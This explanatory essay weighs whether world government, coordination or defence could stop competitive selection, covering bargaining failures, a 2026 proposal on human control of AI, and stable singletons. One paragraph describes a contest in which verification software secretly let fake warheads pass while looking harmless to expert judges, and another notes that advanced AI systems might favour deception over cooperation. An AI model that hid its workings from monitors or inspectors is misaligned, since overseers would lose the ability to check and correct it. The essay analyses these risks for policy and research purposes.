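A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. It might come about through conquest or through states voluntarily handing over their powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can withhold help from a country it believes is building a bomb, but cannot use force against it. If bodies like this gained the power to enforce their own decisions, they would amount to a government. An ideology that does not exist yet might also unite the world. Someone in AD 600 wondering which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and the Byzantine Empire, and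 would have missed Islam.

Coordination without a government works in some small communities. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered sites. They drew lots for starting places, and each moved along by one site a day. A boat in the wrong place was taking another fisher's spot, so the fishers had good reason to police the system themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used cases like this to show that shared resources do not always need a state to protect them. Governments have also agreed worldwide to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but that required countries to give up one group of industrial products, while restraining competition in general would require them to give up growth, and perhaps military strength.

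In practice this condition overlaps with a world government. Assadi is unsure whether the United States under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was one state or several. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so he could say several powers had formed one if they coordinated well enough to stop evolutionary competition permanently.

A defensive advantage is a real alternative to a singleton. The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept foraging because farmers could not easily reach them. Future technology might similarly protect everyone, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

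But safety from attack may not stop selection. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the host pointed out that if whoever reaches a star first keeps it for ever, the people most eager to claim stars will end up with most of them. Assadi accepted that such a race was possible, but replied that eagerness might make little difference to how much anyone gets. Each protected region would also have to control competition among its own inhabitants, so a strong defence might create a need for many small singletons instead of one large one.

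### The lower bound

If all three conditions are absent, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

| Probability that each condition is absent | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
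| 0.3 | 0.03 |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured any of the three probabilities, and they are unlikely to be equal. If states fail to form a world government because they distrust each other, they will probably fail to coordinate by treaty too, so the middle probability should be higher than a forecaster would guess without that information. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, the bound is 0.44.

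The result can also fall quickly. Putting an evolutionary future at 1 percent requires being 99 percent sure that at least one condition will hold, and a person can reach that by being about 78 percent sure of each condition in turn, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. Assadi also allows for humanity going extinct or losing power to AI first. A 10 percent chance of that lowers a bound of 0.34 to 0.31.

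The inequality depends on the claim that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. In the interview, Assadi defends this claim by saying he does not see how else such a future could be avoided, which is a reasonable challenge to critics but not a proof. The claim could fail in at least three ways. Competition might happen to produce a future people would have chosen. Keeping a goal might hinder agents so little that those who value happiness compete as well as those who value only growth. Or moderate coordination and moderate defences might be enough together, though neither would be alone, if people restricted only the few most dangerous practices and protected themselves against the rest.

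A forecaster can allow for these by multiplying the product by the probability that competition takes over when all three conditions are absent. If that probability is 0.8, the product falls from 0.34 to 0.27. This is still too large to ignore, but it is not evidence that a singleton will form, because the probability of a world government is one of its inputs.

### Why bargains fail

States may fail to agree on restraint even when all of them would gain from it. Sometimes the cause is misjudgement. Assadi thinks the First World War might not have happened if Germany, Austria and Russia had known they were starting a total war. But rational leaders can also fail to agree, for two reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon.

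One reason states can fight when a deal would be better for both is private information. Imagine two states that dispute a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning, the stronger expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and the weaker expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. Now suppose the stronger has a secret weapon and puts its chances at 90 percent. It will accept no less than 80, while the weaker, which doesn't know about the weapon, still insists on 30. Their demands add up to 110, more than the territory is worth, so they fight. Revealing the weapon might help them agree, but it might also let the weaker state prepare for it.

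The other problem is commitment. Suppose the same two states agree on the odds and divide the territory 60 to 40, and that the extra land raises the stronger state's chance of winning any later war to 80 percent. The weaker state could then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so it would have to give in to almost any new demand. Foreseeing this, it would rather fight now, when it can expect 30. In Hear This Idea, Assadi cites proposals that Ukraine end its war with Russia by recognising Russian control of Crimea. The usual reply is that nothing would stop Russia from invading again in ten years.

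States could secure their promises with money. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. In a partial precedent, Iran and the United States settled most of their citizens' claims after the Iranian revolution through a joint commission, which drew on frozen Iranian assets. In the territorial example, the stronger state could gain up to 30 by breaking the agreement, so its deposit would have to exceed 30. Such a deposit is feasible for a border or a fishery, but much less so when the gain from cheating might be permanent control of the world, since no state owns enough to outweigh that gain.

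Another suggestion is for rivals to jointly build machines to enforce their agreement. They would have to trust the software, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that can be. Contestants wrote programs that appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, but secretly let a country pass off other objects as warheads and so keep more real ones than it had promised. The code had to look harmless to expert judges. The winner altered how much of the data the program analysed, so that an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material could pass. Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour might rule out this trick, though the two sides could still disagree about what the proofs meant.

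Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly. Some writers expect them to, because they could read each other's code and rewrite their own to make a promise binding. But if these systems resemble present neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains. Better technology could also improve deception, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident about whether it will help cooperation or deception more.

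Bargaining would be easier if the parties wanted less, or wanted the same things. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a risky war becomes less attractive. But this depends on present human psychology, and agents selected for growth might always want more. Some political disputes might also disappear as people learn more about which policies work. A shared elite culture seems a less reliable source of agreement. Assadi has become more doubtful of Hanson's claim that the world's elites are merging, partly because the rulers of Europe were close relatives in 1914 and their countries went to war anyway.

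### The Manchester Compact

A proposal from late 2026 gives some idea of how far coordination has come. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The deal, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact, would ask for ways for people to intervene, incident reports, and outside safety checks, according to EconoTimes's *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

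Reports and independent checks could reduce private information by showing each country more of what the others had built. They would do less about commitment, because none of the reported measures would let anyone compel a country that broke its commitments to comply. The compact would therefore begin with even less leverage than the atomic energy agency, which can at least withhold aid. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs the United States and China to join. Without them, it would not restrain the two countries most likely to lead.

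It is also hard to check compliance when nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Inspectors can count warheads, but no test yet exists to certify that people will stay in control of an AI system.

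*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. A government might do this if it feared, as Bostrom's fourth step implies, that restraint at home would only help its competitors, though it could have other reasons. The compact would become much better evidence of strong coordination if the United States and China both signed it, accepted inspections and agreed to penalties they could not veto.

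### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton would end competition among top-level powers, but its inhabitants could still compete for influence over it, as Hanson expects in *On Evolved Values*. Bostrom's subsidies could encourage this. If a government paid minds to stay conscious and enjoy art, selection would favour those that could satisfy its inspectors most cheaply, whether or not they enjoyed anything. Better inspection would help, but it would also give minds more reason to influence the people who set the standards.

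The government might avoid this if nobody could influence its goals. Assadi, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence could make that possible. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system that enforced the law would not have to age. People could store its goals in many places, correct errors in the copies, and restore an earlier version if the goals began to drift.

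Protection against accidental errors is cheap. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a given digit in a year, and the system compares the copies annually and keeps whatever most of them agree on. With three copies, the digit is lost only if at least two fail together, which has a probability of about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability falls to about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million. This assumes the failures are independent, so the copies should be far apart and not share software that one attack could disable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would disrupt it.

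Deliberate action includes the system's own attempts to improve itself. An AI that kept its goals in a separate file could preserve them by copying the file, but if the goals were spread through the network that also did its reasoning, improving the reasoning might change them. A singleton could at least spend a century checking one upgrade without a rival overtaking it, whereas competing agents that were as careful would grow more slowly. This is a good reason to think a singleton could preserve its values for longer than any competitor could, provided that its founders specified them properly.

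Hanson mainly worries that a world government would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he notes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until their owners replace them. He also notes that legal codes get more complicated, empires rise and fall, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Older firms grow more slowly, though they are no more likely to die in a given year. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable with age. If a world state also became more vulnerable with age, the one in two hundred chance of it lasting a thousand years would be too high, because that figure assumes a constant rate of failure.

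These systems have something in common besides age, however. When software, firms and empires decay, newer rivals usually replace them. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could become slow and inefficient and still remain in power. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a global totalitarian state might even benefit from stagnation, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that tries to pick out the dangerous changes. Decay would then be terrible for the inhabitants without being a reason to expect the singleton to fall. (Organisms do die of old age without any rival, so this doesn't answer all of Hanson's examples.)

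Hanson leaves open whether world government would have to decay, and wonders whether a simple system of largely separate parts might last longer. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies. That would restore some of the advantages of competition, since people could leave a failing region or copy a successful one. It would also restore selection among regions, and the central authority would have to decide how much of it to allow.

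Even a competent world government could be dangerous. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world run by futarchy, his proposal for using betting markets to choose the policies that best achieve measurable goals. If this government aimed to survive as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might block every potential rival while its comfortable population shrank toward extinction.

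Space settlement would be the hardest test of a singleton's control. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* Hanson predicts that a government strong enough to manage competition would forbid interstellar colonies because it could not control them. Bostrom thinks such a government could send only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to pass this desire on to their successors. As technology improved, each generation would have to check its successors more strictly, so that the chance of defection would approach zero.

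Bostrom's plan could work, but only if improving checks reduce each colony's chance of defecting faster than the number of colonies grows. Suppose colonies double in number each generation, and the first has a one in a million chance of defecting. If that chance halves each generation, the expected number of defections is one in a million in every generation, and sooner or later a colony will break away. If the chance instead falls to a quarter each generation, the expected number of defections over all time is only two in a million. Bostrom suggests that a singleton, with no competitors to beat to the stars, could postpone settlement until it had the technology to improve the checks that quickly.
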